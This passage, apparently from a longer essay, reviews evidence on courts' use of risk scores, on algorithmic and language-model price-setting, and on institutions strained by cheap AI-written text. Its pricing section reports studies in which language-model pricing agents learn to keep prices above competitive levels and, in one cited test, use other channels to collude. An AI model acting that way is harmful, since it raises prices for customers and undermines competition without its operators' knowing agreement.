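Virginia used its scores at sentencing. A 1994 reform lengthened sentences for violent crime, so the state set out to free up prison beds by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 past offenders and built a scale from facts such as age, employment and previous convictions. From July 2002, if a person convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of their file read "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", though judges could ignore the recommendation.

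People just below the cutoff are recommended for diversion but otherwise differ very little from people just above it. Stevenson and Doleac found that those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So the advice had an effect, but fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion received diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible with ineligible offenders before and after the change and found no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders were locked up or for how long. Judges had shortened sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high ones. If the scores had helped judges pick out the riskier offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

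Much of the explanation is how judges treated young people. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so the scale rated them as higher risk, but judges have long regarded youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully followed the scale, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it actually rose by 4 points.

Not all of this overruling was clearly a mistake. The score may have correctly predicted who would reoffend, but a sentence also depends on how much blame someone deserves, which the scale was not designed to measure. In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. A more accurate score would not settle whether that is an improvement, because that is a question about how people should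 be punished.

Some of the overruling is harder to defend. In the courts where judges responded most to the scores, the gap between Black and white defendants grew. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but judges were also more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in the gap, although they could not rule out a moderate one.

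Virginia's separate scale for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet average sentences fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from political backlash, much as Albright argues for Kentucky, but this hypothesis rests on a small number of cases.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA before deciding to rely on it. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioner, who acts as the judge at a first hearing, received the score only in randomly chosen cases. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to produce separate ratings of the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A second formula, which reflects local policy, turns the ratings into a recommendation.

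*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for new crimes, for example, 45 percent avoided cash bail when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. But 28 percent of defendants in the group with scores were arrested or charged again, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

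It is hard to measure whether the score helped commissioners judge who was dangerous, because nobody can see how a defendant held on bail would have behaved if released without bail. Randomly choosing which cases are decided with the score gets around this problem. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the score and release 700 people without bail, of whom 140 commit a crime and 560 do not. In another 1,000 cases they have the score and again release 700, of whom 120 commit a crime and 580 do not. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The judges with the score must therefore have demanded bail from about 20 more would-be offenders and 20 fewer of the others, which makes about 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the other 300 defendants in each group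 would have done.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to 1,891 early cases from Dane County. The judge's decisions conflicted with the recommendations in 30.1 percent of cases when the judge did not see the score and 24.5 percent when the judge did, but the rate of mistakes did not change. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, largely because it would have meant requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble if released. In this court, then, the judge was often right to overrule the tool. However, the early data may reflect one person's habits. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the first published analysis covered a single judge.

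*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. In 52.7 percent of all cases decided without the PSA, judges demanded cash bail from someone the tool would have released. With the PSA, the figure was 46.1 percent. As in Wisconsin, the advice changed some decisions, and judges still often disagreed with it. But Utah judges were harsher than the tool, whereas in Dane County the tool was harsher than the judge. The PSA ratings are the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the local formulas, the judges or the defendants.

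Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score measures the wrong thing, because it predicts what will happen without bail rather than what bail would change. One defendant might have a 40 percent chance of rearrest if released without bail and a 38 percent chance with it, while another has chances of 20 and 5 percent. The score ranks the first defendant as the greater risk, but demanding bail from 100 people like the first would prevent 2 rearrests, compared with 15 for 100 people like the second. Their proposed "triage score" would account for what a defendant would do both with and without bail, and for the harm of imposing bail on someone who would have behaved well anyway. They have worked out how to evaluate such a score but have not built one for courts to use.

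This may be why the Dane County trial found so little. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave without bail but behave with it. If that is right, even an excellent score that commissioners always obeyed could have prevented little crime. They also found that the PSA separated high from low risks poorly in that county. They consider both explanations best guesses.

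The county announced in a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the court would receive the PSA in every eligible case from January 3, 2020, four years before the final results came out.

### Would language models be different?

In all these courts, the advice was a score, sometimes with a recommendation. Imai and colleagues used a language model in Utah, but only to analyse the arresting officers' statements for their research, and no judge saw its output. A judge advised by a language model could ask for its reasons and argue with it, which might expose bad advice or make bad advice more persuasive. The court studies cannot show which effect would be larger.

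Findings on risk scores give some reason to expect judges to treat a language model's advice the same way. If judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame, they may follow a language model's recommendation for the same reason. Judges who overrule a score more readily for one group could do the same with written advice. A court could test this by randomly assigning which cases come with the advice, as Dane County did with risk scores, and then checking the outcomes and the groups for which judges overrule it. To measure deference, it could also give judges mock cases in which some of the advice is known to be wrong.

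Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model working alone on the Dane County cases, and it made more mistakes than the judge. But their paper dates from October 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. The test also measured average performance, whereas a common argument for keeping officials in charge is about unusual cases.

Alkhatib and Bernstein argued in 2019 that officials can rethink a policy when a strange case comes up. Suppose a defendant missed three court dates because another county was holding him in jail. A point scale adds points for each missed date and has nowhere to record the reason. A judge who notices the reason can see that the rule was meant for people who avoid court, and can ignore those dates in this case and in similar ones later.

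Farrell and Shalizi think language models are not fundamentally different from older fitted models in this respect. This seems too strong if it means they cannot depart from the usual rule. A current language model can read the file, compare the jail dates with the court dates, explain why the usual rule fits badly and ask an official to review the case. It may still fail to notice that a case is strange. An agency can measure how often that happens by mixing files with known oddities into a test set. It should test its officials on the same files, since a judge with three minutes may miss the jail dates too.

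A language model's reasoning about one defendant does not normally change how it treats the next, unless someone stores the conclusion where the model will use it. To revise the rule for later cases, an agency could have officials decide the flagged cases and add their rulings to the model's instructions, which are much quicker to change than the model itself. The model might then apply the revised rule to every later defendant more consistently than if each judge had to rediscover it. It would apply a mistaken ruling just as widely, so someone with the authority to change the policy would have to approve each addition.

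Requests for review also take up officials' time. Suppose 10 files in 1,000 are strange, and a model flags 8 of them along with 5 percent of the ordinary ones. Officials then have about 58 files to read, which may be manageable. If the model flags 30 percent of the ordinary files, they have about 305, and the 8 that matter may get no more attention than they would have without the flags.

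## What happens to competition when learning systems set prices?

Pricing software often runs without human review, whereas a judge can overrule a risk score. Clark and Ershov (2023) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that, according to developers, a large majority of their customers let the software set prices without human intervention. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in one sample of Amazon's best-selling items had automated their pricing.

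The main worry is algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement between sellers. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so sellers who keep prices high just by watching each other usually break no law. The law has this focus partly because regulators have long thought it very difficult for people to keep prices high without an agreement.

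### Why rivals undercut each other

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a day. If only one cuts its price, drivers switch to it and it earns 15. If both cut their prices, each earns 6. On any single day, a station earns more by undercutting a rival that charges the high price, so both end up with 6 although both would prefer 10.

The stations meet again the next day, however, and a station that undercuts today may face a price war tomorrow. Holding the high price is worthwhile if

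π_M/(1−δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_N/(1−δ)

Here π_M is the profit per period when both hold the high price (10), π_D is the profit from undercutting once (15), and π_N is the profit per period under competition (6). The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, and lies between 0 and 1. The left side is the value of earning 10 forever, and the right side is the value of earning 15 once and 6 forever after.

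Rearranging gives δ ≥ (π_D − π_M)/(π_D − π_N) = 5/9 ≈ 0.56. If δ is 0.5, holding the high price is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21, so the station undercuts. If δ is 0.6, holding is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 24, so the station holds the high price.

Software can raise δ by shortening the time before a rival responds. A firm that values next year's profit 10 percent less than this year's has a δ of 0.9 if its rival takes a year to react, but about 0.9997 if the rival takes a day.

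The condition shows only that high prices can last once sellers have reached them. Reaching them without talking is harder. In early laboratory experiments, people often did so in markets with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four.

### Programs that learned high prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing software could learn to collude by trial and error. They simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. Under competition the price would be about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm's program could choose among 15 prices covering slightly more than that range.

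The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that stores everything it has learned in a table. Each row is one of the 225 pairs of prices the two firms could have charged in the last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells contains an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. After every period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

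new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new row)

The main experiment used a learning rate α of 0.15 and a δ of 0.95. If the old estimate is 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the new row is 6.0, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15. The rule contains nothing about cooperating with a rival or punishing one.

At first the programs chose prices at random, and over time they relied more and more on their tables. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the results with a profit-gain index:

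Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per firm at the end. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1, so a petrol station earning 9 a day would have a Δ of 0.75. The programs reached between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. With three firms Δ was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

High profits might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues tried programs that could not react to a price cut because they had no memory of past prices, and programs that gave little weight to future profits. Both kinds earned only modestly more than they would have under competition.

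Calvano and colleagues then took trained pairs of programs and forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases the forced cut lost money overall. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

### The dispute about punishment

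Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind and found the same high prices and the same reaction to a forced cut. Then they switched off the learning and forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A price rise gives the rival more customers and no reason to retaliate, yet in 960 of the pairs the rival cut its price. In about nine pairs out of ten, every possible starting point led back to the same prices. Prices could therefore recover after a forced cut without a rule for punishing cheats.

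Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each frozen program. On average, that plan earned 17.5 percent more than the partner program was earning. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy usually loses money, but a longer plan that accounts for the rival's reactions is profitable. They conclude that prices stay high because neither program ever tries such a plan.

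Calvano and colleagues had calculated that in about half of their sessions neither program could do better against the other, and that the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that calculation considered only one departure at a time. Less training also explains part of the gap, since the gain fell to 10.4 percent when they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule. Their case against the punishment reading is still strong, at least for this simple kind of program.

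Customers pay the high price under either explanation, but an investigator who searches the software for a retaliation rule may not find one. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the re-paired programs kept learning. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Replacing one seller's software might therefore lower prices only temporarily.

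### Language models as price-setters

Q-learning is slow. In a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls this kind of learning impractical in a live market. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the re-pairing results suggest that much of the coordination would be lost when the program faced a real competitor. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that some faster methods reached collusive prices much sooner, although only in some runs.

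Large language models avoid most of this delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, each model received up to 100 periods of price history and its own notes from the previous period, then chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a machine, and the models could communicate only through prices.

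Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The first produced profits close to a monopolist's, while the second produced a Δ of about 0.55. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

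The models' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first version of the instructions. The average profit corresponded to a Δ of about 0.43, well below GPT-4's result but still far above the competitive level.

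Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied how similar the sellers were. Two identical, patient sellers set prices 22 percent above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the two-seller competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One told to consider only immediate profit | 10% |
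| One unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One replaced by a Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| One replaced by a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Real competitors differ in many of these ways at once, so results from identical sellers probably overstate the danger. But Keppo and colleagues compared every price, including those for five sellers, with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, so the average of $1.51 that they observed was still about 15 percent too high. They also ran each condition only ten times, and Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two sellers had different instructions.

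Both groups used simple markets in which each seller had one product and could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Instructions can also discourage collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit request to avoid it, and other researchers have experimented with rules and sanctions for colluding agents.

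### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the database to study what happened to margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

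No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from how stations set prices. They looked for sudden changes in four things: how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. If at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, which is consistent with when the software arrived.

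Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, for example because their managers expect business to improve. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. When a brand's head office subsidises the software, it encourages adoption for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

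In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, put the increase there at almost 40 percent compared with places where no station adopted it. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about 3 cents to the price. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same colleagues estimated the two-station increase at 28 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

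Two findings suggest that adoption raised margins by weakening competition rather than simply by improving demand forecasts. Margins changed much less at stations with no local rival, though better forecasts should have helped those stations too. Where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, while their response to price increases stayed the same.

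The study can't show whether separate programs learned this independently. Assad and colleagues could not see which product a station used, and according to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or petrol brand.

### RealPage and shared data

Competitors may reach high prices without any trial-and-error learning if they buy pricing advice from the same supplier and that supplier uses each one's private data to advise the others. A supplier that wanted the two petrol stations to earn 10 each could recommend the high price to both. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub.

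RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for apartments. Landlords gave it information that competitors can't normally see, such as the rents tenants had agreed to pay, vacancies and lease end dates. The software combined this with demand forecasts to recommend rents daily. More than 20 private lawsuits followed in 2022 and 2023, and in August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states also sued. They alleged that landlords handed over their data knowing that competitors did the same, and that RealPage pushed them to follow its recommendations, partly through a setting that accepted them automatically.

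RealPage replied that landlords could reject any recommendation, that the software often recommended lower rents to fill empty apartments, and that rents had risen because the country had too few homes.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found some support for both sides, using data from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with pricing software raised rents more in good times than other nearby buildings and cut them more in bad times, as software that responds well to demand should. Rents were also higher where more landlords used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each apartment priced this way. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 in December 2024, while the same administration was suing the company. Both estimates depend on a model of what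 landlords would have charged if they had competed, which nobody can observe.

In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. Under its terms, RealPage could no longer use competitors' current private data to recommend rents. It could train its models on competitors' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and it would have to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, and it could still advise many competing landlords at once.

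Restricting sellers' access to data can weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol-price case in which a settlement cut off one firm's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened afterwards. A firm that cannot see its rivals' price cuts cannot respond to them quickly, so its own price becomes steadier and rivals have less reason to compete on price. This is the opposite of what Keppo and colleagues found in their simulation. The RealPage settlement applies to all of the software's users, so it may not have the same effect, but rents need monitoring after the change as well as the data.

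### What the state laws cover

California and New York both passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes suing easier, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers.

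New York's law is stricter but applies only to rented homes. It took effect in December 2025. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from two or more landlords. The state treats this as an illegal agreement even if the landlords have never spoken to each other. The ban covers public as well as private data. RealPage challenged it in court in November 2025 as a restriction on free speech. A separate New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't address collusion.

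Neither state clearly bans what happened in the simulations. Two shops that separately ask the same language model for prices, using only competitors' public prices, might be using a common pricing algorithm as California defines it, but they would probably not be breaking the law without an agreement or coercion.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with a human manager. The later findings show that cutting a rival's price and watching for retaliation would not be enough, because the Q-learning programs reacted in much the same way to a price increase. The regulator would also have to pair the software with unfamiliar competitors and compare its prices with the competitive level.

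### New sellers and buyers' agents

High prices attract new sellers, which should eventually bring prices down. Calvano and colleagues tested a version of this by letting an extra firm enter and leave at random. This disrupted collusion more than any other change they tried, although Δ remained not far below 0.60. The entrant was always the same firm, and it came and went regardless of price, whereas high prices in a real market might attract several newcomers at once, each with different software. New entrants matter more for online shops, which someone can open in a day, than for petrol stations or apartment buildings.

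Buyers may also use AI agents. An agent that compares every seller before each purchase would make customers more sensitive to price, but this may not prevent collusion. A seller that undercuts would now win almost all the customers and earn perhaps 19 instead of 15. However, the price war afterwards would also be fiercer and might leave each seller with 1 instead of 6. The δ needed to keep prices high is then (19 − 10)/(19 − 1) = 0.5, slightly lower than before. This is consistent with the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, in which Δ stayed above 0.77 even when customers regarded the two products as identical.

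Agents could do more by bargaining. Suppose one agent combines the orders of many buyers and gives them all to the seller with the best price, so that a seller who undercuts once earns 40. The δ needed rises to (40 − 10)/(40 − 6), or about 0.88. If the agent also keeps the deal private, the other seller may take months to notice, and the threat of a quick price war deters undercutting much less. This argument rests only on the model, and it assumes that the agent works for the buyers and takes no commission from the sellers.

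## What happens to institutions that relied on writing being costly?

An employer choosing among strangers has to guess who will do the job well. A carefully written letter used to help, partly because most unsuitable applicants wouldn't take the trouble to write one. Courts, academic conferences and government agencies also benefited, often without planning to, because drafting a lawsuit or a research paper took enough work to limit how many arrived. Language models have removed much of the work of writing such documents.

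### Effort as a signal

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly act can reveal something about the person who performs it. Suppose only some job applicants are able. Writing a tailored letter takes an able applicant 2 units of time and trouble, and takes the others 6 because they need longer to understand the job. Sending one is worth 4 units to anybody, because employers favour people who write. An able applicant gains 2 units by writing and anyone else would lose 2, so only the able write. An employer who receives a letter can then be certain that its sender is able, even if the letter contains nothing useful.

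If software writes letters at almost no cost, all 100 applicants send one. Only 20 of them are able, so choosing someone because they sent a letter is no better than choosing an applicant at random, and the employer has five times as many letters to read. Employers will eventually stop rewarding letters, but applicants may keep sending them in case a missing letter counts against them.

This can happen even if letters still cost something to write. If software halves the costs to 1 and 3, both are below 4 and everyone writes. If it mainly helps the able, so that the costs are 1 and 5, only the able write and the letter is still a useful signal. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI makes applicants harder to tell apart under some conditions and easier under others.

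### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the site added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The site recorded who used that tool and how long each worker spent between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half on average, so even a small effort could work as a signal.

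To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about it, such as whether the worker understood the task. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18, giving double weight to the questions about tailoring. Proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

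The number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Judging by their clicks, employers considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63. Before ChatGPT, a better proposal, scoring one standard deviation higher, improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth only $14.85. Hired workers had also been about 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating for each extra point their proposal scored, but that link disappeared. Workers who spent longer on their applications still tended to do better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

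These findings come from records of real applications and hires. The site doesn't record workers' ability, however, so Galdin and Silbert needed a model to estimate who lost out. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability from the price they asked and the effort they made. When they simulated the same market without written proposals, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse once price mattered more. Their reputation and other public details didn't help much, because these explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Average pay fell by 5 percent, while employers were roughly as well off as before because they paid less for weaker workers.

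The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, because it assumes that proposals carry no information, while real employers still gave them some weight. The actual rate of completed jobs after ChatGPT was 99 percent of the earlier rate. Hiring may not have become much worse, or AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their work. There is good evidence that proposals became a weaker signal, but the estimates of who gained and lost depend on the model.

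### Papers, lawsuits and comments

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In early November 2026, STOC's public list for the 2027 conference had 1,665 submissions. The organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, and had limited each author to five papers. Submissions to ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

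Some of these papers may be excellent. STOC's organisers say AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author knew the subject, and the organisers now worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

Change has been slower in the courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers brought 11.3 percent of these cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent afterwards. Their share had barely moved in the years before the release, but it reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The total number of cases rose by only about 3 percent, so the main change is in who files.

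The timing is consistent with AI causing the rise but doesn't prove it. Cohen-Sasson therefore searched complaints in two categories with large rises, including civil rights, for signs of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length and words that chatbots overuse. After subtracting the share of older complaints with the same features, he estimated that about 14 percent of the freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release looked AI-drafted. The method can't identify AI use in a particular complaint, and it misses people who used AI only for advice. The share may be higher by now. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection.

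The complaints that looked AI-drafted cited more law than the others. Among the freely written complaints whose cases had ended, though, courts dismissed 61 percent of the AI-flagged ones and 54 percent of the rest. Perhaps easier drafting brings in weaker cases that people would once have dropped, or perhaps software makes weak arguments look stronger to the people filing them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

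US agencies must also invite comments on proposed rules and answer the significant ones. The evidence that AI has flooded agencies with comments is weaker, and the best-known flood came before chatbots. In 2017 someone tried to influence federal rules for internet providers with fake comments. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, regulators noticed only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so similar. A language model could now word each one differently. Pollsters have a similar problem with chatbots that answer surveys.

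### When AI reads what AI wrote

An institution with too much to read can use AI to help read it. The 2027 timetable in the *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists an "AI review" that authors receive along with the human reviews. STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, lets its reviewers use language models to check proofs and search for earlier work, but expects them to judge the papers themselves.

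The Freelancer.com study illustrates this risk, although Galdin and Silbert did not design it to test machine reading. They scored proposals with an AI model, which gave those from the site's writing tool an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. An employer who used the same model to pick the best proposals in 2024 would have favoured the ones written by AI. By then, a high score no longer predicted good work, even if it was accurate about the text.

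Machine reading is more promising when the content matters regardless of who produced it. The correctness of a proof does not depend on its author, and software can increasingly check it. Similarly, a flaw in a proposed rule is worth knowing about even if a chatbot helped write the public comment that describes it.

### The comment nobody expected

Public comments raise a different problem, because automated tools tend to miss the rare, unexpected ones. Berliner argues in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy* that this matters because much of the value of public participation comes from telling officials about problems and solutions they had not considered. A point made in only one comment forms no pattern, and a new point won't fit categories chosen beforehand. Farrell and Shalizi quote Berliner as saying that governments wanting to learn things that are both specific and new would have to accept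 serious biases or major inaccuracies. Keeping to familiar categories could also entrench existing political inequalities, since people whose problems officials already overlook would remain invisible.

In a worked example from Microsoft, a language model examines comments using a prepared list of questions about benefits, timing, international competition and so on. It could easily miss an unexpected objection that the questions don't cover. Erickson (2026) interviewed agency staff who handle public comments and found that some use chatbots more casually, pasting in comments and asking for a summary or the main themes. One interviewee asked, "Is it accurate and what effort is needed to verify the product?"

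Berliner's argument is strong against summaries, but an agency can also use a language model to look for unusual comments. Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* suggested in 2023 that AI could pick out distinctive comments instead of summarizing them all. A current model can read each comment separately and compare it with a list of points the agency already knows. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 20,000 comments as new, officials would have about 200 extra comments to read, which is feasible. But anyone who knows an agency is looking for unusual comments can have a chatbot invent thousands of them.

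No published study seems to have tested Berliner's claim on the models of late 2026. A test would be fairly easy to run, because agencies explain in their final rules how they responded to significant comments. Researchers could choose a recent rule that changed because of a single comment, give a model all the original comments, and see whether it finds that one. The rule would have to be newer than the model's training data. Staff who had not worked on the rule should try the same task, with the time they would normally get.

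Even perfect automated reading might change little, because politicians are often unresponsive for reasons other than a lack of information, as Berliner points out. Automating the replies, which the advocacy group Public Citizen lists among possible uses of AI, also carries a risk. An article on the legal blog Notice & Comment argues that the duty to answer critics improves rules because it makes officials test their own reasoning. An official who signs a reply drafted by software may skip that step.

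### Who gains from cheap writing

The old system was hard on people who wrote badly or couldn't pay for help, and AI helps them most. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that access to its writing tool increased workers' chances of hearing back from an employer. The weakest writers' letters improved the most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), weaker applicants' cover letters also improved most, but the applicants didn't get more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that did little to influence recruiters.

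Galdin and Silbert found little sign that employers used to reject good programmers for bad English. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured tailored proposals but showed no clear preference for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. Since each job in their study went to at most one worker, any applicant's gain from a better letter was partly another applicant's loss.

Lawsuits are different because one person's valid claim doesn't cancel another's, although both may wait longer for a judge. Cohen-Sasson notes that if more people file and the same proportion win, more people get a remedy. He found no significant difference in win rates, but only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side, too few to show whether the rates differ. People who lose may also benefit from getting a hearing. But the new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly the poorest.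 Among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share whom courts excused from prepaying the filing fee fell from 42 to 36 percent.

The case for making writing easier is probably strongest for public comments. According to Holm and Goodwin's *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (2025), individuals often submit copies of the same message with little new information, unlike well-funded interest groups. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* suggests that AI could help ordinary people organise what they know into comments that are more likely to influence an agency. For example, a nurse who has noticed that a hospital rule won't work could explain why in the terms the agency uses. Galdin and Silbert expect easier writing to do harm when people mainly want to persuade and to help when they want to inform.

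### Whom each response shuts out

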